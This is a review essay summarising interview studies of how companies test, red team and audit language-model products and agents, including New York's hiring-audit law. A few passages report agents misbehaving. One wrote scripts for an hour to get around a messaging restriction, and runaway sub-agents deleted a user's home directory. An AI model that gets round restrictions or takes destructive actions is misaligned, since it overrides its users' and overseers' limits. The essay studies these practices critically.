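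In the last part of the interview, each developer drew a bow-tie diagram, a form of hazard analysis used in other safety-critical industries. The risk goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the risk, and protective controls go between the risk and its consequences. For example, if the risk is that an agent deletes the wrong file, one cause might be a vague request, and the consequence is lost data. Making the agent ask before it deletes anything would be a preventive control, and making every deletion reversible would be a protective control. Developers in the study had used both controls.

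Many controls worked by limiting what the agent could do on its own. Fifteen developers had restricted how freely their agents could adapt, for instance by fixing the possible responses in advance, and one had turned an agent into a predefined workflow. Another said that the more a team limits an agent's tools, the less valuable the agent becomes. Fourteen had added a check on the agent's work, but the checker was often another language model. Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, and one pointed out that each new model-based check adds another point of failure.

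All of these developers worked for one company, and the researchers recruited only people who had already dealt with agent risks. Lyu, Williams and colleagues found similar problems at other companies in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). They interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 others. All of them built agents that write or maintain software.

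One interviewee described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction on broadcasting messages. Another described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. A third said everyone knew the work was dangerous but "we run with our eyes closed" for efficiency.

In the survey, 80.8% of those who rated the idea thought it effective to enforce the most important limits outside the prompt, for example by denying the agent access to files it does not need. This is opinion rather than a test result, but the reasoning is sound, because an agent that forgets its instructions still cannot use permissions it was not given.

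### How product teams test

A team can only choose sensible controls if it can tell how well its product works. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners about how they evaluate products built on language models (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Their employers ranged from fewer than five people to more than 500. Most participants built on models that other companies had trained, so they could change the instructions and surrounding software but not the model.

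Twelve of the 19 participants started with what they called a "vibe check", trying the product informally to see whether the output felt right. One participant called these checks irreplaceable. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts such as lawyers, and 13 tried automated tests. Nobody reported running the large general benchmarks, and one participant said these were "bordering on useless" for their product.

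A vibe check can be methodical. A designer working on a creative writing assistant kept a huge spreadsheet in which she ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters. She asked whether each line would sound like a real person if she said it aloud, and whether it sounded like that character. She then gave each result a mark out of ten and compared the totals to find the best prompt. The scores were her own impressions, and she said it was all "based on vibes".

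Others used their impressions as a starting point. A researcher at an educational company noted what he liked and disliked in the generated stories and turned his notes into written criteria. A data scientist who worked on law enforcement tools prompted the model informally to decide what to look for, then generated many responses under different settings for users to rate.

van der Maden and colleagues argue that teams need such judgements because of the way language models behave, and that researchers should help teams make them more systematic instead of trying to replace them. That is persuasive for fiction, where no answer key exists. It is less persuasive for a product that writes up medical conversations, where one participant said a single wrong word could undo the rest of a report.

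The result of a vibe check also depends on who does it. One team's chatbot seemed fine to its developers until a young Black woman tried it and found it patronising. In one test, the technical staff thought an odd response was a bug, but the user was delighted with it. Simple ratings do not settle such disagreements, because users can give a thumbs-down without explaining what went wrong.

Large companies have not solved the problem either. Fifteen of the 20 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed worked at big technology companies, and 18 of the 20 said they had no trustworthy way to tell whether their agent's output was good. Even software agents, whose code can be run and tested, are hard to grade. The tests may be out of date, and a better solution may fail them. Passing them also reveals little about whether the code will be easy to maintain, or whether the agent has what one participant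 called taste, a good developer's sense of where to make a change.

### Why public benchmarks go unused

Academics have published many free datasets and tests, but teams still invent their own. To find out why, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners between June and August 2024 for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a social group, portrays it more negatively than other groups or ignores its existence. Six participants worked at big technology companies, and the rest at start-ups, large companies in other industries and a nonprofit.

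The participants knew of many public tests, but no more than two of them used any one test. Every participant had rejected some tests because they did not fit the product. One, for instance, needed to test workplace conversations, but the available material covered ordinary chat. Similarly, a list of racial stereotypes may have little to do with how a particular system demeans people.

Participants also doubted that the tests measured what they were meant to. One examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender. Another said every public benchmark the team used had a few rows that made no sense, which cast doubt on the rest. Half the participants were uncomfortable using any public test, because a model's training data may have included the questions, so the model could score well without being any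 safer.

Even a good test could be hard to adopt. Some licences ruled out commercial use of the data, and some tools would have required a company to send customers' data outside the company. One participant's employer wanted about 30 cases that must never fail, and it was unclear how to get those from a benchmark with thousands of cases. Other participants had no time to search for existing tests and found it quicker to write their own.

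Harvey and colleagues sent unsolicited emails to 73 practitioners, which led to one interview. They found the other interviewees through contacts, social media and referrals, and think their sample probably leans towards people who had trouble with public tests. The interviews date from 2024, and newer tests may suit practitioners better, though concern that models have already seen the questions is unlikely to have faded.

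Five of the 12 interviewees said they often put off measuring a harm if they could see no clear way to reduce it. This is understandable for a team with limited time, but it makes the harms nobody knows how to fix the least likely to appear in a company's test results.

### From a bad result to a repair

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about its machines. For each question, a search tool finds passages in the product manuals and a language model writes an answer from them. The team scores the answers for groundedness, meaning how well the passages support them, and the average is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This example is hypothetical, but practitioners in these studies reported each of the difficulties that follow.

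The team may not know whether a score of 0.5 is bad. One company chose to measure groundedness largely because product managers understood it and it was the metric colleagues "were rejecting the least", but nobody had agreed what score would be too low. Harvey and colleagues interviewed someone who had the same trouble with public tests, which give a score without showing when it becomes a problem.

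The score may also be unreliable. If the team runs the test again and gets 0.6, it has to work out whether anything has improved. A participant in the study by Lyu and colleagues ran an unchanged agent twice, got different scores, and could not tell whether a failure was due to chance or a design flaw. More runs would help, but each one costs money, and running the full test after every change can be too expensive.

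If the score really is low, someone has to find the cause. The search tool may be finding the wrong passages, or the instructions may encourage the model to guess. The manuals may also be incomplete, so the model invents advice to fill the gaps. In that case the fault began with the data, as in the cascades that Sambasivan and colleagues described, and rewording the instructions will not fix it. One of the 19 practitioners asked, "Which dials do I change?" Another had found that the fault could lie in a combination of six components, and the team then had to write a new set of tests to find it. A third said it was sometimes easier to start again.

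A team that knows the cause may still be unable to fix it. Another department may own the search tool and have other priorities. One IBM developer had to work around a security flaw in a tool from another team, which did not consider the flaw urgent. The model may belong to an outside company that updates it without warning, so the score can fall even though the team has changed nothing.

Finally, someone has to decide to act on what the team finds. At the company that chose groundedness, a researcher asked what would happen if the score was 0.5. The best answer she got was that the team would "monitor for trends", and nobody replied when she asked whether it would withdraw the product. A data scientist elsewhere said that when problems were found late, his colleagues released the product anyway and promised to deal with them later, but he didn't expect anyone to ever pay for the repairs.

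van der Maden and colleagues call this difficulty the results-actionability gap, and 17 of their 19 participants described some form of it. The result can be means–ends decoupling, with every required evaluation done and the product no better. The difficulty was familiar across very different companies, though the researchers did not follow any test result through to a repair.

Hazard analysis might help with some of this. The data scientist who complained about late findings favours system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which a team lists the outcomes it must prevent, turns them into requirements, and ties every test to a requirement. For the chatbot, one such outcome would be a customer following a safety instruction that the chatbot invented. The team might require every safety instruction to match a passage in the manual, and could agree in advance to withhold any answer that fails.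 It would then know what a failed test meant and how to respond.

The same data scientist said that STPA lets a team intervene at once because the team knows which requirement failed. But knowing that would not necessarily reveal the cause, and he also described hunting for a fault among six components. It is also unclear how much the bow-tie diagrams at IBM help. Developers could fill one in during an hour-long interview, but they did so for a risk they had already tried to reduce, and nobody tested whether the exercise made a product safer.

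van der Maden and colleagues also advise teams to plan their evaluation before they build, keep a record of what they learn, and change one thing at a time. Changing one thing at a time would show the chatbot team whether new instructions raise the score. It could still miss a fault that appears only when two components interact, such as a search tool that returns too many passages and a model that loses track of long ones.

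## Interviews with red teamers

Red teamers try to make a system fail, whereas product teams mostly test whether it does what its users want. Governments and companies have made large claims for red teaming. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study of the wellbeing of red teamers and content moderators, starts from a July 2023 promise by leading AI companies to the White House that they would test their systems, internally and externally, before releasing them. That October, President Biden ordered developers of models that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health to share the results of all their red-team safety tests.

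In their essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), all at Microsoft Research, discuss that order, which is no longer in force. They did no new study for the essay. They note that OpenAI featured red teaming prominently on the page announcing its video generator Sora. In their account, developers present red teaming as proof of responsibility, and regulators count on it to prevent harm. Some critics call it "security theater", a performance that makes people feel safe without protecting them. Gillespie and colleagues complain that what little the public knows about red teaming comes from the companies' own publicity.

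Testers can also have different aims. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* that a commercial developer may want to prevent false answers or banned content, while an organisation concerned with national security may want to know whether a model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A test that satisfies one may be of no use to the other.

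### Pressure on red teams inside companies

More than half of the 17 people whom Ren and colleagues interviewed in China had done red teaming for less than a year, and none had done it for more than four. One safety researcher said that on a typical day he read about new threats, planned tests with colleagues, simulated attacks and wrote a report suggesting improvements. Suggesting improvements is traditionally the job of the blue team, which defends the system, but several organisations combined the two roles. Eleven interviewees said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. Serious problems found that late are expensive to fix because developers have to redo finished work.

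Ren and colleagues call it "organisational resistance" when a company does not want to make the changes that a finding calls for. Their best evidence comes from two outsourced red teamers, who test clients' systems. One said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team (the defenders) win to avoid trouble later. The other's team tested weather-prediction software and found they could pause the sensors linked to the AI. The team had also invented weather disasters as test material, and managers at first thought these might draw people to the product on social media. Later the managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. The red teamer said the fault lay in the system's basic design and the defenders could not repair it.

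These two accounts are specific and hard to explain away, though Ren and colleagues refer to leaders in one place and clients in another, so it is unclear who was angry. Their third case is weaker. An engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. But the pressure she described arose because early results fell short of Apple's App Store standard, so the tests seem to have mattered.

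"Organisational inertia" means that a red team finds little because its surroundings discourage a hard look, even though the system is not safe. A university researcher said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults that follow from the training, and so walk into the defenders' traps. An outside expert on risk remembered a manager telling the team to use its imagination, because engineers would already have fixed any weakness documented online. If the engineers had not in fact fixed them, nobody would have found out. (*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines the effect of instructions through past exercises and controlled simulations.)

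In another example of inertia, psychologists advised on a therapy chatbot, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when a machine sent them the standard questionnaires. Ren and colleagues reasonably conclude that experts cannot stand in for users, but the example does not show a red team missing a danger. They also do not report any particular harm that the researcher or the risk expert had seen a team overlook. Inertia is therefore the least well supported of the three findings.

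The paper's remaining term, "organisational mediocracy", covers companies that find harms but deal only with the worst of them, usually to satisfy a regulator. A red teamer at an e-commerce company said regulators were unlikely to single her company out, so it put shareholders first and would "aim to be the second least" compliant with safety rules.

Two other interviewees used lists of sensitive words in their testing. At a social media company, four people divided up a list to monitor a bot that wrote comments, and they discussed only what was on it. The risk expert checked whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four or five thousand terms compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms. The e-commerce worker described a deliberate policy of doing little, whereas these two described only following the lists they were given. The lists probably reflect Chinese rules on online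 content, so companies elsewhere may do the minimum in other ways.

Some accounts were more encouraging. The engineer who worked on the therapy chatbot said that when a tester showed signs of distress, the team arranged for a counsellor to follow up. The outsourced red teamer whose boss had wanted the blue team to win found a quicker way to produce test material. After that, he said, his team eventually began to lead the exercises.

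### How datasets define harm

Red teamers in companies often get their definition of harm from a manager, a client or a regulator, while academics often get theirs from a dataset. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of hostile prompts, and found that they understood red teaming in two ways. Twenty saw it as a search through the practically endless range of things someone might type. They judged a method by how often its attacks succeeded, how much of that range it covered and how varied its prompts were. The other two saw it as a classification task, like detecting hate speech, in which people have already labelled examples as harmful or harmless.

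The researchers attribute this difference to participants' training. They associate the search view with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and the classification view with natural language processing. Their figures do not fit this explanation well. Fourteen participants described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, and only four in machine learning or reinforcement learning, so most of the 20 searchers must have come from other fields.

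All 22 participants had a background in computer science, which probably matters more. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming language models. One participant saw a need for such experts, saying it takes a professional to judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas are accurate.

Some participants reused datasets because they had little to choose from when they began, and others because they wanted to compare their results fairly with earlier papers. But anyone who reuses a dataset also inherits its creators' definition of harm. BeaverTails, a widely used collection, sorts questions into 14 categories of harm, and a participant who reused it found that many of its harmful actions were the same action reworded. Another participant mostly chose prompts about illegal acts because he thought fake news about celebrities was less serious. Participants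 rarely challenged the definitions they inherited, though one removed 100 prompts about copyright from a dataset because he disagreed with the labels.

People who built their own datasets had to make such choices themselves. A team studying social stigma asked people for examples and read the literature, then kept the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), who conducted 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events, ask who gets to define problematic behaviour in a model. Many of the dataset researchers left that definition to whoever had already published a popular dataset.

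Researchers tend to leave context out of these datasets because they want prompts that work for any model and any user. One participant, who was working abroad, struggled to judge whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful because the law there differed from the law at home. Two others were unsure whether a model that supplied the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song had infringed copyright. Researchers cannot settle such questions with a general-purpose dataset. One research scientist began by asking what the application was for, such as customer service at an insurance company, but most participants had no particular product or group of users in mind.

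Most participants also left out long conversations. Nineteen of the 22 tested a model's reply to a single message, although a model that refuses a harmful request at first may comply later in the conversation. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite Singhania and colleagues, who found certain models 71% more vulnerable after five exchanges in English. Single exchanges are presumably easier to collect and score.

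Scoring replies is a serious problem in large red-teaming exercises. Researchers often have another language model judge the replies because there are too many for people to read; one competition produced more than two million chats. Using a model as a judge introduces another definition of harm, and one participant found that the score for the same prompt could change from one run to the next. It is also unclear how to score a reply that opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful answer, or one that offers instructions for a bomb that could never work.

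Harm can also depend on the language, so a researcher who tests in only one can miss bad answers. One participant described asking a model whether prolonged phone use would affect a person's eyesight. In English, the model said sarcastically that going blind now would save trouble later. In Chinese, it dismissed the worry and encouraged the person to carry on.

Yet most red-teaming datasets are in English, and researchers who build on them are likely to produce more English ones. Translation would not fully solve this because a polite English phrase can sound strange in Korean, as another participant pointed out. One participant did run sessions in Spanish and Basque.

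These omissions fit what product teams told Harvey and colleagues about public tests that did not suit their products. Companies' private red teams may leave out less, since a company that sells a chatbot in Korea has reason to test it in Korean.

### Why people attack language models

Many people began attacking language models without being employed to do it or planning to build a dataset. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023. ChatGPT had just been released, and formal red teams for language models barely existed. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions and found others by snowball sampling. Participants included research scientists, software developers, an artist and someone who did the inventory at a cannabis farm.

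Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from the interviews instead of testing one they already had. The participants had no agreed name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming. The researchers chose "red teaming" and defined it by five characteristics. Red teamers look for a model's limits, mean no harm, work by hand and build on one another's discoveries. They also try things without knowing why they work, which Inie and colleagues call an alchemist mindset.

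Most participants did their red teaming in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many were also worried about harm, and one wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have the technology under control. Others hoped to find a job or enjoyed the attention on social media. Most attempts took between 15 minutes and an afternoon of trial and error, often with ideas borrowed from other people online. Even people on a professional red team, who had planned their method carefully, looked for ideas on Twitter. Developers kept updating their models, so an attack that worked one day could fail the next.

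Most participants kept no orderly record of their prompts or the model's answers, though many thought they should keep one. Without a record, nobody can easily repeat an attack to check whether the developer has fixed the weakness.

The finding that red teamers mean no harm is partly true by definition, because the researchers chose to study people who shared their attacks openly, and relied on their accounts of their motives. The researchers also studied red teaming when it had only just begun. According to *PersonaTeaming* (2026), red teaming in companies now competes for time within release cycles, and policy analysts, domain experts and product managers increasingly share the work. Someone who has to finish a set of tests before a launch is less likely to be doing it for fun.

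### Working conditions and distress

People who red team for a living often have to write and read disturbing material. In mid-2023 Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who worked with such content and interviewed 22. Most were content moderators or data labellers. Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did red teaming.

One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how people talked there, then go through the material with the team. Some interviewees described what psychologists call moral injury, distress at having done or witnessed something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. Red teamers could feel worse about what they had made a model produce when they did their job better. One interviewee was relieved to work from a prepared list of prompts because someone else had thought them up.

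The survey suggests milder effects. Red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with harmful content, while most respondents overall spent 30 to 40. Across the whole sample, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, and people rated their sleep between fair and good. All respondents said they had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. One interviewee did not feel affected enough to go, and another said the wellbeing sessions were not for vendors.

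Zhang and colleagues later presented their findings to 14 content workers, who were less likely to recognise moral injury than most of the other problems. This is weak evidence about red teamers, since only one of the 14 listed AI testing as a role.

Red teamers in the Chinese interviews reported less support. Most companies offered no formal psychological help, and one red teamer told Ren and colleagues that staff had to look after their own mental health. The work also tended to go to low-ranking staff. One red team consisted of four part-time interns, and another had six junior members facing a blue team of 17 senior engineers.

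The e-commerce red teamer said that managers had gradually moved all the testing for AI-generated pornography to women. Men had complained about how the work affected them or had left, and managers thought women were less likely to quit. Her account is detailed but covers a single workplace, and she was one of only two women in the study.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red teaming carries a risk that content moderation does not, because red teamers play the villain and help create the material. They call this interactional labour. Their evidence is mostly indirect. In a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, for instance, participants showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. The stress was weaker when the character communicated only by text, which is closer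 to what most chatbot red teamers experience.

Pendse and colleagues also acknowledge that red teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about the work. OpenAI has written that red teamers need mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent, but that statement does not show what its own red teamers receive. The interviews leave little doubt that the work distresses some people, but the samples are far too small to show how many.

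### Whether red teaming is for show

A company could run tests just for show and ignore the results. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming becomes "performative" unless the company tracks the problems its testers find, prioritizes them, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new ones. A company could also test sincerely but so narrowly that a good result is weak evidence of safety, a problem known as means–ends decoupling.

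The accounts of the two outsourced red teamers give the strongest support to the charge that companies ignore results. One heard that his side should lose, and the other had to stop after finding a serious flaw. But the test of the weather software does not seem to have been only for show. It was a real test, and the managers, who had apparently expected good news, would hardly have been furious about a result that didn't matter to them.

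The word lists and single-message datasets support the criticism that the testing is narrow. But a word-list test is suitable for a regulator who wants certain words kept out of a chatbot's answers. The test becomes misleading if the company then tells customers that the chatbot is safe in general.

Other accounts are evidence against the charge. The people testing the clothing app had to meet an outside standard before release, and the safety researcher sent his suggestions to the relevant departments. One dataset builder told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that the team cared most about fixing vulnerabilities. The hobbyists interviewed by Inie and colleagues didn't have to satisfy a regulator, though some wanted an audience.

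An interviewee in the study by Zhang and colleagues said that the company was releasing so many features that the red team was "always overbooked". This might mean that product teams valued the reviews, or only that the company needed a sign-off before each launch.

Hardly any of these people could see the whole process. Someone with a few months' experience may never have followed a product from its first test to its release. An intern or a contractor is unlikely to attend the meeting where managers decide what to do about a report, and may wrongly conclude that the managers ignored a flaw that they fixed months later. Red teamers may also believe that a manager acted on their report when the manager thanked them warmly but did nothing.

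Doctoral students who publish datasets know even less about this, because they usually have no product to repair and depend on companies for access to models. OpenAI cut off one participant's lab because its red teaming broke the terms of use. Experienced red teamers at large companies could say more, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that non-disclosure agreements may prevent them from raising concerns in public.

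Managers have evidently pressured some red teams to be lenient, so a company's statement that it has red teamed a product is weak evidence that the product is safe. The interviews cannot show how often managers do this. A dated list of each red team's findings and the fixes that followed would be much better evidence, but none of the researchers report having seen one.

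## Interviews with auditors and outside evaluators

A red team's findings usually stay inside the company, but auditors normally write a report, which some laws require companies to publish. Researchers can then compare what auditors say in interviews with the published reports.

An auditor's access depends largely on who arranged the audit. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. In an internal audit, employees who did not build the software examine it. In a commissioned audit, the company pays an outside firm to examine it. In an uninvited audit, a journalist or academic tests the software without the company's help, perhaps by sending in invented applications. Researchers use different terms for commissioned audits. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes them as "second-party", while other researchers call any audit by an independent outside firm "third-party".

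Internal auditors get more data and cooperation than outsiders, but they work for the company they are judging. Commissioned auditors have a similar conflict of interest. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) points to other industries in which companies compromised auditors by choosing, paying or employing them. Uninvited auditors avoid this conflict but often cannot get the data they need.

Internal auditors can also miss harms that users would notice. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had tried to involve users in audits. The practitioners hoped that users would find problems their teams had overlooked and supply evidence to persuade colleagues that fairness mattered. They struggled to recruit people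 with the relevant experience and to guide them without steering them towards problems the team already knew about. Relying on majority votes was also risky, because if only members of a small group recognise an insult, the majority will vote that the output is harmless and the audit will miss the bias.

### Where audit tools run out

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, 2024) catalogued 390 auditing tools, including software, checklists and guidebooks. They also held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, among them technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. They recruited mainly through their own professional networks, and most of the interviews were with people in North America.

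Most of the tools help auditors either set standards or measure and explain how a model performs. The researchers counted 184 of the first kind, such as checklists and statements of principle, and 116 of the second, though a table in the same paper gives 194 and 126. Only two tools help auditors explain their results to a wider audience, and about a dozen help people campaign for changes afterwards. The counts measure what people have built, which may not be what auditors need. A statement of principles takes little effort to write, and some interviewees found such documents too vague to use.

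Auditors have to improvise much of their work. An outsider may not know that a system exists, and public databases of AI incidents mostly record harm that has already happened. Once auditors have chosen a system, they have trouble getting data. Companies built most of the dozen or so tools that give outsiders controlled access to models and data, and often require auditors to explain in advance what they want to study. One auditor from a nonprofit said companies usually let in only people "willing to say nice things" about the technology.

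Many uninvited auditors collect their own data. One journalist described building scrapers (programs that copy information from web pages) for almost every project and constantly repairing them. Scraping can break a website's terms of service, and auditors feared prosecution under American anti-hacking law. They also had some reason to fear retaliation, because in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated. Even auditors with good data spend a long time making sense of it. One government auditor said 90% of the work was finding out what the tables and columns meant, and Ojewale and colleagues found no tool designed to help with that.

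The journalist nevertheless distrusted invitations to look inside a company, arguing that such access could be "a trap" because it shows so little, and that a system's outputs are what affect people's lives. This is a good argument for auditing a search engine from outside, since anyone can see its results, but it is less convincing for hiring software, whose rankings only the employer sees.

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini found similar gaps in an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). According to Ojewale and colleagues, 62% used existing tools, but only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit. More than 65% said their audits lacked accountability, which the survey defined as a commitment by the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time. Laws could require such a commitment, which audit tools can't provide.

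### What New York's hiring law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and has enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. It covers employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor examine the tool each year, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell applicants that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine them $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

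The auditor compares how the tool treats people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 45 of the women. The auditor divides the women's selection rate, 0.45, by the highest rate, the men's 0.5, and reports an "impact ratio" of 0.9. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

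American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city's Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing that figure and may keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore buy the same software, and only one would need an audit. The company that makes the software has no duties under the law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules largely leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret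 it.

### What auditors said about the law

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues sent 42 invitations and, between July 2023 and January 2024, interviewed 17 people who worked under the law. Some of the researchers had commented publicly on the draft rules, so they were not neutral, but they also report praise for the law. One interviewee compared it to the first pancake, which is always awful but makes the later ones better.

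The most common complaint was about the law's scope. One interviewee said the first obstacle was clients asking whether an audit was worth the money. Another said the definition of a covered tool "creates huge loopholes". People who knew how the city had drafted it blamed lobbying by software vendors and large employers.

Interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared clients for audits and others conducted them. Several also advised clients on how to reduce bias, and two certified that an audit had followed a proper procedure. Two people who helped clients prepare refused to call themselves auditors, because they thought an independent auditor should assess a system without giving advice. Another interviewee said that working closely with clients on their data improved the audit.

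Both positions are reasonable, but an auditor who has advised a client is partly judging their own advice. Two interviewees pointed out that American law forbids financial auditors to sell certain other services to the companies they audit. Groves and colleagues also heard that some employers had asked another internal department to do the audit, which they considered independent enough.

Getting the data was the main practical difficulty. The employer has to arrange the audit, but the vendor often controls the data, and vendors worried about exposing their systems. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what the audit required. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between clients and vendors were an obstacle. The first auditor also complained that the city gave almost no guidance on how to choose a sample, so anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick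 rows that would give "stellar results".

Some employers had no record of applicants' sex or ethnicity, and a few wrongly took this to mean that their tool could not be biased. Auditors often guessed these details from applicants' names, although the rules forbid it. One client without data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the American population is female.

The law did have some effect inside companies. One auditor said it got clients thinking about responsible AI, and several auditors sold clients broader help with responsible AI. The interviewees hardly mentioned job applicants, whom the city had meant to protect. One said applicants' needs were so different from companies' that a firm like theirs did not have to satisfy both.

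Most of the interviewees sold audits or related services, so they had a motive to blame vendors and vague rules for weak audits. Readers can check some of what they said against the published reports.

### What the published audits show

In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants, including 11 that had posted both. The researchers chose employers that hired Cornell University graduates or offered many internships, so the results may not hold for other kinds of employers, such as warehouses or restaurants.

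The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some presumably used no automated tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some employers may also have posted their reports where the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has nothing to publish.

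Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios fell short of 0.8. Yet auditors had told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall short of 0.8. Wright and colleagues also report that several audit providers said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to publish it.

Together, the two studies suggest that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones. On their own, the published ratios could equally mean that the tools were fair, and the auditors' remarks could not show how few reports had appeared. Employers have a motive to withhold a bad result because rejected applicants could use it in a lawsuit. A lawyer might advise that the city's fine is the smaller risk. Wright and colleagues knew of one employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and the employer did not reply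 when they asked about it.

Fear of bad results probably doesn't explain all the missing reports, because many organisations evidently published an unflattering number. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found a larger collection of 116 audits that employers and vendors had published by November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This doesn't contradict the earlier count, because one report can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%.

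The documents also support what auditors said about poor data. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown. In the example above, the tool had an impact ratio of 0.9 for women. Suppose another 20 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 120, or 0.375, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If all 20 were women and the tool advanced them, the ratio would rise to about 1.08.

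Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure dropped to 28%.

The problem may be worse than the auditor who worried about hand-picked rows thought. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. In some audits the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, and in others every group had exactly the same selection rate. Even if the auditor does the arithmetic honestly, readers can't learn from such an audit how the tool treats real applicants.

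Interviewees had also suspected that the city's department was ill-equipped to enforce the law. The department relied on complaints, and in 2024 Wright and colleagues knew of none. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work, which the law firm DLA Piper summarised in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the accuracy of the department's checks on employers and its handling of complaints, with three quarters of test calls going to the wrong place.

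The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from a consultancy that carries out these audits. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, more staff and more money, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warned businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement. That warning is about the department's work in general, so it is weak evidence that the hiring law is working better.

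### Outside evaluators of frontier models

Frontier AI companies also invite outsiders to test their models, often to find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or do other serious harm. The company that builds the model invites the evaluators and controls what they can see, whereas the auditors in New York worked for one company and needed data from another.

For *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) surveyed public evaluation reports, standards and research papers, and consulted experts. They found that evaluators often have only "black-box" access, which means they can send prompts and read the replies, and sometimes the model's written reasoning, but cannot examine the model's internal workings.

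A model may refuse to help with an attack that it is capable of carrying out, so evaluators are less likely to mistake a refusal for inability if the company gives them a version that does not refuse. If they can also inspect the model's internal activity or train it further, they may find dangerous abilities that they would miss using prompts alone.

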